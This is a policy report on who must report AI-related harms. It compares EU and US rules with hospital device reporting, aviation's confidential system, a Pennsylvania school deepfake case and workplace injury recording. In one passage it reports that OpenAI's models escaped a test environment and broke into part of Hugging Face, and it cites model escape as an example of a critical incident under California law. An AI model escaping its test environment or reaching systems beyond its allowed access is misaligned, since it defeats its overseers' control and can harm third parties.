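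Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. Whether a system predates them depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model, so a company could buy an old model of recruitment software in 2029 and owe no incident reports. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

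The official guidance is also unfinished. The act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. According to another law firm, Hunton, the draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

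The amendment also changed who receives some reports. If the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the provider usually reports to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. Deployers outside that company stay under national supervision. The AI Office must pass the provider's report to the regulator in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the harm happened. If a French employer used a recruitment system whose provider has its European base in Ireland, the French regulator might hear of an incident only if the employer reported it.

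### Why a school chatbot may fall outside

In education, Annex III lists AI as high-risk if it decides who gets into a school, evaluates what pupils have learned, assesses what level of education suits them or monitors tests for cheating. In employment, it covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and some task allocation. A chatbot that explains fractions or drafts emails does none of these. If a tutoring chatbot gives a pupil advice on self-harm and the pupil is badly hurt, the harm is serious enough to report, but the school may have no duty to do so because the chatbot isn't high-risk.

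A chatbot that judges a pupil's mood could also fall outside the act's high-risk category. Where the act doesn't ban emotion recognition, it treats it as high-risk only if the system relies on biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats a system that infers emotion from the way someone types as biometric, but not one that analyses the content of a text. A counselling chatbot that infers distress from a pupil's words would apparently not count as biometric.

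The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may bring more systems into the high-risk category. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. On this reading, an office assistant sold for "all your HR work" would be high-risk. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a provider could avoid this classification by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials.

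A deployer that uses a system for a purpose its provider excluded can become the provider itself. If a school starts grading essays with a general chatbot that isn't classified as high-risk, it may have changed the system's intended purpose and taken on a provider's obligations under the act. The school would then have to investigate serious incidents in a system it didn't build. Few schools could find the cause of a failure without documents and technical access from the original company. The company would normally have to provide these, but the amended act exempts it if it clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one.

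The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. This duty falls on the company that provides the model, so it doesn't fill the gap for schools and employers.

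### Who must report in the United States

American AI incident laws mostly apply to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. The Act places no duty on a school that uses such a model. New York has passed a similar law for developers, due to take effect in January 2027.

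Duties on deployers are rarer and cover particular fields. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies that make or operate self-driving vehicles to report certain crashes. Colorado's 2024 AI act included a duty for deployers to tell the attorney general about discrimination by a high-risk system, but legislators postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect. An employer may also have to report a serious injury at work, whether or not AI played a part.

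The oldest close model is the duty on hospitals, which also applies to AI software if that software counts as a medical device.

### Hospitals and medical devices

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended reporting duties beyond device manufacturers to the facilities that use the devices. It covers hospitals, nursing homes, and outpatient surgery and treatment centres, but not doctors' offices. The reports ultimately go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator.

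| Event | What the hospital must do | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Report to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Report to the FDA within 30 days |
| Serious injury | Report to the manufacturer within 10 working days, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Report to the FDA within 30 days |
| Malfunction that hurt nobody but could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Nothing, though it may report voluntarily | Report to the FDA within 30 days |

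The threshold for reporting is low. A hospital must report when it has information that "reasonably suggests" a device caused or contributed to the harm, whether through a fault in the device or a mistake by the person using it. Under the FDA's rules, the hospital becomes aware of an event when its medical staff do, so managers can't avoid the duty by not asking them.

The statute addresses the fear of lawsuits by generally barring people who sue a hospital from using its device report as evidence, unless whoever made the report knew it was false. Under the rules, a report also isn't an admission that the device or the staff caused the harm.

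### How well the hospital duty worked

Before the law, less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, according to *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it.

Professionals are most likely to report the gravest cases of child abuse, whereas the GAO found that hospitals were least likely to report the most serious device problems. A plausible explanation is that when a child is gravely injured, people mainly blame someone other than the professional reporting it, but when a device causes a grave injury, they may also blame the hospital. The GAO's finding can't prove this, since the worst device problems may differ from minor ones in other ways.

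The GAO reviewed the system again in *Improvements Needed in FDA's System for Monitoring Problems With Approved Devices* (1997). The FDA was receiving many more reports by then, but it couldn't process them fast enough for them to serve as an early warning. The two GAO reports show that a new reporting duty can move the bottleneck from the reporter to the recipient, as happened with Pennsylvania's child abuse hotline. Because they measured different things, they don't show how much the share of problems reported had risen.

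Evidence about hospitals themselves came later, when the FDA began inspecting 17 of them in December 2015 after two scandals. One involved duodenoscopes, flexible tubes for examining the gut, which had spread drug-resistant infections between patients. The other involved power morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body and can spread undetected cancer.

In October 2016, Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, said that some of the hospitals had not reported deaths or serious injuries as the law required. Some had no adequate reporting procedure, and staff often didn't know about the duty or had no training in it. The FDA had chosen these hospitals because of known problems, so the results can't be used to estimate a national rate of non-compliance. But Shuren believed these hospitals weren't unusual, because many others sent the FDA few or no reports.

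The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, nearly all from manufacturers. Hospitals must send most injury reports to the manufacturer first, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hospitals don't have to report, so the imbalance alone doesn't prove that hospitals are failing to report. Counting reports by sender would therefore be a poor test of an AI law under which deployers report to developers, who then report to the regulator.

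Reviews of patients' records give a better idea of what reporting systems miss. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department took a sample of harmful events that doctors had found in the records of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, and asked the hospitals whether their internal systems had recorded them. The systems had recorded about 14 per cent of the events.

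Classen and colleagues found an even lower share in 2011, in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. They searched 795 patient records from three hospitals with several methods and found 393 cases of harm. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

Both studies counted all kinds of harm, including infections and drug reactions, much of it unrelated to faulty devices, so neither figure shows how often hospitals illegally failed to report. But a hospital can't report what its staff never told it, so these internal systems limit what any regulator can learn. A school or employer without an internal system for recording AI failures would probably do worse.

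### Why failures go unreported

**Staff may not realise that they should report a fault.** In the inspector general's study, hospitals said that staff did not think 62 per cent of the events were reportable. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff normally reported but didn't this time. The inspector general suggested giving hospitals a list of events to report, which would address the first problem more than the second.

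Morcellators, which surgeons use to cut tissue, show how a dangerous product can seem to work properly. The FDA first cleared one in 1991. According to a 2017 GAO report, the FDA received its first reports of a morcellator spreading cancer in December 2013, around the time a patient's case became public. More than 200 further reports followed within two years. The tools had cut tissue as intended, so surgeons may have seen a later cancer as bad luck or a misdiagnosis rather than a device problem.

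Generative AI makes this problem worse because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. A broken infusion pump may sound an alarm, but a chatbot can invent a safe dose for a chemical in fluent sentences, and the employee who follows the advice may blame himself. Employees might report such cases if they were asked whether anyone was hurt after following AI advice, but would not if they were asked about "malfunctions".

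**The cause of harm is often uncertain.** A hospital can usually lock away a suspect pump and test it, but a chatbot may give a different answer to the same question the next day, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime. If a pupil harms herself after months of conversations with a chatbot, nobody may ever know how much the chatbot contributed. Teachers who see uncertain signs of abuse often wait for proof before reporting, and deployers are likely to do the same.

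The EU and the FDA both ask for a report before anyone has proved the cause. This leaves the investigation to the provider, which has the technical knowledge but also an interest in the result. The deployer may hold the only copy of the conversation, so its most useful contribution could be to save that copy and record the time and system version before anything changes.

**A report can be used as evidence against the company that files it.** Suppose a company's chatbot injures a customer, who could claim €1 million. If the company stays silent, it has a 10 per cent chance of having to pay. If it reports the injury, the customer's lawyers may learn what happened, and the chance rises to 40 per cent. Reporting therefore raises the company's expected payout by €300,000.

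If the regulator catches one silent company in ten, the fine must exceed €3 million to outweigh that cost. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for deployers that break their duties under Article 26. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A €15 million fine would outweigh the cost only if the regulator caught more than one silent company in fifty.

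A rule that keeps reports out of court reduces the legal risk of reporting without increasing fines, but neither Article 26 nor Article 73 of the EU AI Act includes one. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does state in its template for incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That is weaker protection, because a claimant could still try to use the facts in the report.

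The hospital duty shows that legal protection isn't enough either. Hospitals under-reported even though claimants couldn't normally use their reports. The protection covers only the report, so lawyers can still look for the underlying facts in medical records or by questioning staff. It also doesn't protect a hospital's reputation or a nurse who fears her manager, and it can't reassure staff who have never heard of the duty.

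**Each party may expect the other to report.** Suppose a provider and a deployer would each report 60 per cent of failures if they thought nobody else would. If both reported independently at that rate, the authority would hear of 84 per cent of failures. But if each reported only 30 per cent because it was counting on the other, the authority would hear of 51 per cent, less than the 60 per cent it would hear of if only one of them had the duty.

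A reporting chain also loses reports at each step. If hospitals told manufacturers about half of all serious injuries, and manufacturers passed on 80 per cent of those, the FDA would hear of 40 per cent.

The duodenoscope infections suggest that hospitals and manufacturers can both fail to report. *Preventable Tragedies*, a 2016 report by Democratic staff of the US Senate's health committee, concluded that none of the American hospitals with an outbreak appeared to have sent the manufacturer the required form. Some had told the manufacturer informally, and may have thought that was enough. Olympus, the largest manufacturer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to charges that included failing to file required reports on infections, and agreed to pay $85 million.

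The AI Act partly avoids this weakness by having deployers inform both the provider and the authority. It would work better if the authority gave each incident a number that the deployer and provider both had to quote. The authority could then match their reports and notice when one was missing.

Patients and other outsiders can also report incidents that staff miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of an emergency room where staff reports identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also found some. A pupil or customer who saw a chatbot's answer may be the only person with a reason to complain about it.

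### Aviation's confidential alternative

American aviation also gets people to report their own mistakes by promising them some protection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

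The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust a programme run by a regulator that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

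A pilot who makes an error, such as flying at the wrong altitude, sends NASA an account of it. Analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

The immunity is limited. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot

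- reported within ten days,
- broke the rule by accident,
- was not involved in a crime or an aviation accident, and
- has had no FAA finding of a violation in the past five years.

The FAA also can't use the report itself as evidence against the pilot, except in cases of crimes and accidents.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, recently about 100,000 a year. This shows that professionals will report their own errors in large numbers when the recipient can't punish them and reporting brings some protection. The system also shows that an organisation can protect reporters' names for decades and still publish useful accounts.

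The total number of reports doesn't prove that the system captures most errors, because nobody knows how many errors pilots and controllers never report. Several people may also report the same event. The immunity encourages some reports more than others, since a pilot has most to gain by filing when a controller has already noticed the mistake. A rise in reports could mean more flights, more errors, better awareness of the immunity or greater trust. The total also can't show how many accidents the reports prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

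Collisions between aircraft and wildlife provide better evidence on coverage. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91 per cent of collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent. But a bird strike often leaves a dent and doesn't embarrass anyone, so people may report it far more readily than their own mistakes.

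The aviation system protects individuals, and a version for AI would be easiest to set up if it did the same. A teacher could tell an independent body that the school's chatbot had given dangerous advice, even if she had ignored a warning about using it. Protecting the school or the provider would be harder. A report of a wrong altitude could describe any of thousands of flights, but a report of a distinctive chatbot failure might identify the company even without naming it. AI users also have no obvious equivalent of a pilot's licence to protect, unless a regulator starts to penalise them individually.

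Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are meant both to help people learn and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Confidential reporting hasn't replaced compulsory reporting, and aircraft operators must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents.

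AI deployers could have the same combination of compulsory reports for deaths and serious injuries and a confidential channel for mistakes and near misses. The channel would suit only failure reports, because a risk report would be useless without names.

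## What should schools have to report?

Schools should have to report sexual images that pupils make of one another with AI as soon as a staff member reasonably suspects they exist. An alert from monitoring software is weaker evidence, so someone at the school should check it before reporting it. A child abuse hotline is the wrong place to report harmful advice that the school's own AI tool gives a pupil, and most schools have no obvious alternative.

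### The Lancaster Country Day case

Two boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, took girls' photographs from social media and used an AI application to make the girls look naked. In November 2023 one of them sent an altered picture of a girl to a chat room of other pupils, apparently by mistake. That month someone sent a tip to Safe2Say Something, an anonymous school-safety tip line run by the state attorney general. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, the tip named a pupil and described a rumour that he had shared AI-altered nude images of other students online.

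The school received the tip. Scolforo reported in *A teen boy has been removed from school after fake images* (2024) that Matt Micciche, the head of the school at the time, later told police the accused boy had denied the allegation. The district attorney found that the school did not contact the police or ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline, at that time.

More information reached the school in May 2024. One mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse*, that she had found her daughter crying at school and had told the principal she would call the police if the school didn't. Parents went to the police that month, and the school reported the matter to ChildLine on 4 June. Investigators eventually found 347 images and videos on the messaging platform Discord and identified 60 victims, 48 of them pupils at the school.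 Stalnecker says in *Lancaster Country Day AI incident moves lawmakers to push changes* that some girls didn't learn they were victims until November 2024, a year after the tip.

Police charged the two boys in December 2024, but the district attorney, Heather Adams, concluded that no staff member had broken the reporting law. Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse excluded harm by one child to another, except for listed crimes such as rape, sexual assault and indecent exposure. The list did not include making or sharing sexual images.

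### Did the gap in the law cause the silence?

The gap explains why nobody faced prosecution for failing to report. It is a weaker explanation for the school's earlier silence, because the school was always free to report and did so in June 2024 under the same definition. News From The States' *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials* repeats the view that administrators held back because of the gap. That could be true only if they knew about the exemption in November 2023. Parents assumed there was no exemption, arguing in a letter described by Government Technology that Micciche should have gone to the police because he was a mandated reporter.

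The school had a rumour and a denial, and people who suspect abuse often wait for proof. That would explain its silence at least as well.

The school may also have thought that the authorities already knew. In a motion to dismiss a federal lawsuit by pupils and parents, it argues that the tip had gone to the attorney general's office, which counts as law enforcement. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school also says that it reported the findings of its own investigation to that office in December 2023. This is a defendant's account, and it is hard to reconcile with the district attorney's finding. But the attorney general's office told Scolforo that it generally sends tips to the police or school staff for review, and had done so in this case. The school and the state could each have believed that the other was dealing with the tip.

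A fee-charging school also has a reputation to protect, but the public evidence doesn't establish that this influenced the decision.

In Bucks County in 2025, two middle school pupils made sexual deepfakes of 12 girls, and this too went unreported to the police, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House*. KYW Newsradio's *Pa. lawmakers want to expand mandatory reporting requirements to cover AI deepfakes* attributes delays in several districts to staff not knowing how to handle such images. A clearer definition should help with that confusion, but it won't help staff who are waiting for proof or who think someone else has already reported.

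### What Pennsylvania now requires

Governor Josh Shapiro signed House Bill 2474 in late October 2026. The table combines press accounts of the signed law with the more detailed wording of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026) as introduced in April. Legislators later amended that wording.

| Part of the duty | Pennsylvania's rule |
|---|---|
| Who must report | All mandated reporters, including school staff |
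| What they must report | Child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material and anything a minor made; also hazing |
| Threshold (as introduced) | "Reasonable cause to suspect" that the material exists |
| Recipient | ChildLine; the state then forwards the report to the police |
| Time limit (as introduced) | Immediately, before telling the person in charge of the school |
| Start | 90 days after signing, so in late January 2027 |

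The 90-day figure comes from WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026). The original bill would have allowed a year. Legislators added hazing from a separate Senate bill after a grand jury criticised football coaches who had failed to report it, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026).

Forwarding every report to the police closes a gap seen in the Lancaster case. When the school finally called ChildLine, it did not also notify the police, and the criminal investigation began only because parents had done so.

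Requiring a teacher to report before she tells the head is also sensible, because the head then can't stop the report by disagreeing. England's new duty is looser, since school staff can fulfil it by reporting through their designated safeguarding lead (Dave, 2026, *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026, mean for schools?*). The teacher should at least get confirmation that the lead has sent the report. Pennsylvania's bill has a similar problem. It requires only one report from each institution, so a teacher who wrongly believes that a colleague has already reported may do nothing.

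Requiring schools to report more kinds of incidents doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished for failing to report. Pennsylvania's list of reportable incidents already included indecent exposure between pupils when the district attorney reviewed allegations about a school lacrosse team. *Former teacher, three students charged in Manheim Central football team hazing* (Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, 2026) reports that she found no wilful violation of the reporting law in the lacrosse case.

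### Objections to the new duty

A state Senate hearing in November 2025 considered Senate Bill 1050, parts of which went into the new law. Most of the reported testimony supported a wider reporting duty, and witnesses' doubts were mainly about how it would work.

Leslie Slingsby runs Mission Kids, a centre that supports abused children. Slingsby (2025), in *Testimony on the Harm of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, pointed out that Pennsylvania's definition of a child requires a real person, so a teacher who found a sexual image of an invented child might not have had to report it. Under the House bill, the existence of the material triggers the duty to report, so a teacher doesn't have to work out whether the child is real.

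Someone still has to sort synthetic images from real ones. Slingsby warned that police already receive so many synthetic images that real victims are harder to find. She wanted staff to report these images, but a duty to report every one would leave more of the sorting to investigators. Pennsylvania's last big expansion of mandated reporting brought far more reports than its hotline, ChildLine, could answer, so the state should check now whether the hotline has enough staff.

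Senator David Argall asked how a law could keep up with the technology, and no one on the panel had a clear answer, according to Government Technology's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Consider AI Deepfake Reporting Bill*. Cathleen Palm of the Center for Children's Justice, an advocacy group, has suggested that legislators review the wording every year or two. The Senate bill's sponsor, Tracy Pennycuick, said her legislation would require a review every two to three years, but neither the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1050* (2025), as amended that October, nor the House bill as introduced contains such a requirement. The omission is unfortunate, because the Lancaster gap arose when legislators updated the criminal law on AI images in 2024 but neglected to update the reporting law.

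**The hardest objection concerns the children who make the images.** In juvenile court, the Lancaster boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*, the judge ordered six months' probation, 60 hours of community service and $12,000 in restitution for the victims' counselling. This was a restrained response given the harm, and the juvenile system is meant to rehabilitate.

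But they made hundreds of images over a long period. A 12-year-old who makes one picture, shows it to a friend and deletes it would trigger the same report. The bill's sponsor, Nikki Rivera, sees this as an advantage and says there is "no guesswork in whether or not the child meant to do it". Read literally, the bill as introduced could also cover a photograph that a 16-year-old took of herself and sent to her boyfriend. England's duty makes an exception for some consensual activity between teenagers, and Pennsylvania should consider one too, because pupils who expect the police to get involved may stop asking teachers for help.

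The case for a low reporting threshold is strong for images made without consent. Western Australia's experience suggests that a duty initially limited to sexual abuse can find real cases, and a sexual deepfake is easier to recognise than most signs of abuse. Schools are also badly placed to investigate. If a head questions the accused boy first, the boy can deny everything and delete the files. In the Lancaster case, police didn't seize a phone until nine months after the tip, and they still found unrelated child abuse images on it. A tip that names a pupil and describes what he has done should be enough to require a report, even if he denies it.

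The police can then decide how seriously to treat a single picture made by a 12-year-old. A report shouldn't make prosecution mandatory, and the school should have to arrange help for the child who made the images as well as for the children in them.

The girls in the pictures also needed to be told, which a report to ChildLine doesn't do. Pennsylvania schools must already notify all parents within 24 hours if someone brings a weapon to school, as WHYY's *New laws will take effect in Pa. in 2026* describes. Schools could have a similar deadline for telling the families of pupils in sexual deepfakes, with a short delay if the police ask for one. This duty shouldn't extend to all parents, because that would only spread the story.

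### When software flags a pupil

Many schools use software that scans what pupils write, search for and store on school accounts, and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. The alerts are often wrong. In Lawrence, Kansas, a product called Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. The Associated Press analysed the district's records in 2025 and found that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues. Homework had set off more than 200 of them.

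The district judged that only a little over a third of the alerts deserved attention. The true share could be higher if officials dismissed alerts about pupils who needed help. The records also can't show how many pupils were in danger but never triggered an alert.

A false alarm can also do harm. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some may have saved a life, but the figures don't show how many were necessary.

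Having a counsellor review alerts before the school reports them can prevent many false reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious danger during a year. The software flags 8 of them, and also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 990, or about 30 pupils. If the school forwards every alert, it reports 38 pupils, of whom 8 (21 per cent) are in danger. If a counsellor first dismisses 25 of the false alerts and one real one, the school reports 12 pupils, of whom 7 (58 per cent) are in danger. But the pupil whose real alert was dismissed goes without help unless someone notices her another way.

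A school's duty to report should begin only when a trained member of staff has read an alert in context and reasonably suspects that the pupil is in danger. Schools could avoid this duty by leaving alerts unread, so the law should set a deadline for reading them, such as the end of the same school day. If nobody reads alerts at night or during holidays, the school should tell parents, who may otherwise assume that someone is watching.

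Who should receive a report depends on the danger. Under Pennsylvania law, quoted in VictimLaw's *23 Pa.C.S. § 6311* (2025), a mandated reporter needs reasonable cause to suspect "that a child is a victim of child abuse". A pupil who searches for ways to kill himself may not be a victim of abuse. He needs a counsellor, usually his parents, and an ambulance if he has already taken pills. If another pupil writes in an essay that her stepfather beats her, the school should call the child abuse hotline without ringing home first.

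A named lead would be useful because somebody has to make these distinctions quickly and remember last month's alert about the same pupil. The lead should record why he dismissed an alert, so that someone else can review his decisions. But a teacher who suspects abuse should still be able to report it herself.

For most pupils whom software correctly flags, a duty to offer support would do more good than a duty to report. A lonely 14-year-old may need a weekly conversation with a counsellor, and a visit from a child protection investigator could teach her not to write down how she feels. Automatic reports would probably also fall more heavily on poor families, who already face more unnecessary reports. Pupils without their own computer do more of their private searching on school laptops, so the software monitors more of poor children's activity than of rich children's.

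### When the school's own AI tool fails

If a tutoring chatbot tells a pupil how to hide an eating disorder from her parents, no AI-specific law in most of the United States requires the school to tell anyone about the chatbot. The EU's reporting duty for deployers, once it applies, will probably not cover ordinary tutoring chatbots either. Schools may still have duties under privacy law if a tool leaks pupils' records, or under a contract with the provider.

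Pennsylvania's new law is an odd exception. As introduced, the bill requires staff who suspect that AI-generated child sexual abuse material exists to report it, whoever made it. If a school's own image generator produced such a picture, even by accident, a teacher would apparently have to call ChildLine. ChildLine would then send the report to the police, but that version of the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the company that made the generator.

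That is a poor route for failure reports, which need a different recipient from risk reports. In the eating disorder case, the school should first deal with the danger to the pupil, then separately report the fault to the provider and a public body. The public body matters because a chatbot might give the same dangerous answer once in each of 200 schools. Each school would see a single strange event, and only someone who receives all the reports could see the pattern.

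The threshold for reporting should depend on harm. Schools could report any case in which a pupil was seriously hurt, or could easily have been, and an AI tool's output may have contributed. Chatbots make too many small mistakes for a regulator to want a report of each one, so a school should at most record a wrong date in a history answer in its own log.

The lead's main job here would be to preserve the conversation. But reporting an incident involving the school's own tool also draws attention to the school's decision to buy it, so the head may prefer to treat the incident as a pupil's misuse. Teachers, pupils and parents should therefore be able to report to the public body directly and in confidence.

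Some failures need a remedy more urgently than a report. If grading software has marked down 30 pupils because of their dialect, the school should have to tell them and have a teacher mark their work again, because notifying a regulator won't restore the places they lost on an advanced course.

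## What should employers have to report?

Employers should have to tell a regulator when an AI system kills or badly injures someone, or when they learn that it has discriminated against workers or applicants. For most other AI incidents at work, it would be enough for employers to keep a record that an inspector can read. But a law that relied on employers alone would miss many incidents. American employers have had to record work injuries for more than fifty years, and they still leave many out.

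### Recording and reporting work injuries

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to record ordinary injuries and report severe ones quickly. The table gives the main rules as GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) describes them.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an injury or illness in a log | Employers with more than ten employees, except in some industries | 7 days |
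| Send OSHA the year's totals | Workplaces with 250 or more employees that must keep logs, and those with 20 to 249 in certain industries | Once a year |
| Report a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | All employers | 24 hours |
| Report a death | All employers | 8 hours |

The log covers injuries that need more than first aid or that lead to time off, lighter duties or a change of job. Most employers do not have to keep one; GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) put the exempt share at 83 per cent.

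Many employers don't send in the yearly totals, even though they only have to copy them from a form they already keep. GAO estimated that OSHA received totals for 46 per cent of the workplaces covered in 2018, up from 35 per cent in 2016. In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed, and posted reminders to about 27,000 of them.

### How many injuries are missing

Amputations are a good test of whether employers report injuries because they are hard to overlook. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health identified 120 serious amputation cases from workers' compensation claims, but employers had reported only 38 of them to OSHA. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018) cites this study and an estimate by OSHA's former head that employers fail to report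 perhaps half or more of all severe injuries.

That estimate dates from 2016, a year after OSHA extended the duty to cover single hospital admissions, when many smaller employers hadn't heard of the change. If ignorance were the main reason for underreporting, reports should have risen as more employers learned of the rule. According to OSHA, employers sent about 830 reports a month from January 2015 to April 2017, but about 750 a month in 2024. Severe injuries may have become rarer, but there is no sign that employers now report the half that used to go unreported.

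For less serious injuries, researchers match compensation claims with an annual government survey that employers fill in from their logs. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Establishment Characteristics in Injury Underreporting*, did this for nine years of claims in Washington State and estimated that employers had included 70 per cent of the claims that belonged in the survey. Small education employers were among the worst at reporting.

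Other estimates vary widely. *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* compared the same kinds of records in six states and estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries involving lost time between 1998 and 2002. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, matching studies have put the missing share at between 20 and 70 per cent, while other research found only a small undercount.

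Some of the missing cases may not have belonged in the survey. Rappin, Wuellner and colleagues (2014), in *SOII Undercount Research*, asked 103 Washington employers about 171 claims absent from their survey answers. In over a third of cases, the employer said the injury didn't qualify, for instance because the worker missed no work until after leaving the job. Most of the rest were missing because of mistakes in the log or the survey form. A regulator might not accept all these explanations. Matching can also understate the undercount, because an injury the worker never mentioned to anyone appears in neither set of records.

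### Why injuries go unrecorded

An injury reaches the log only if the worker mentions it and the record-keeper then writes it down. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies of whether workers report. Across the studies, between 20 and 91 per cent of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or the compensation system. The range is wide partly because the studies counted different things. The 91 per cent figure is for nursing home workers who had had back pain in the past three months and hadn't claimed compensation for it, which is much less surprising than not reporting a broken arm.

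Fear is a common reason workers don't report injuries. In GAO's 2009 survey of clinicians who treat injured workers, 67 per cent had seen workers who were afraid of being disciplined for reporting. Half knew of workplaces that rewarded staff for low injury counts. Under such schemes, one worker's report can lose the whole team its prize. Most of the clinicians thought these rewards encouraged safe work, but more than three-quarters also believed that they sometimes stopped workers from reporting.

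Employers have their own reasons to underreport injuries, since a high injury rate can raise their insurance premiums and lose them contracts. About 53 per cent of the clinicians surveyed said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries. One described a manager who took a worker from clinic to clinic until somebody certified that the injury needed only first aid. The survey relied on clinicians' recollections and couldn't count the injuries that went unrecorded because of this pressure.

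Incentives also affect the person who keeps the log. Earlier interviews in Washington, summarised by Rappin and colleagues, found that claims were more likely to go unreported where the employer judged the record-keeper's performance by injury rates. A company that pays its head of AI a bonus for a low incident count should expect more incidents to go unreported too.

Many omissions are honest. Safety+Health's *Disorganization, communication breakdowns lead to inaccurate recordkeeping* describes another Washington study, in which 90 per cent of employers had broken at least one recording rule, often because they were disorganized. Employers also leave out injuries when they doubt that work was the cause. In one state's data, the government survey captured up to three-quarters of amputations but at most half of the cases of carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist condition. Like carpal tunnel syndrome,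 harm from AI will often develop slowly and be hard to trace to a cause.

### What changes recording

Using injury records to decide which plants to inspect can make those records less accurate. In late 1981 safety officers began checking a plant's injury records before deciding whether to inspect it, so a low count could spare the plant an inspection. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, compared places with and without the new procedure, using data on 3,059 uninspected plants. Reported injury rates fell by an estimated 5 to 14 per cent where the procedure could apply. Some plants may have become safer to avoid an inspection, but it was easier to leave injuries out of the records.

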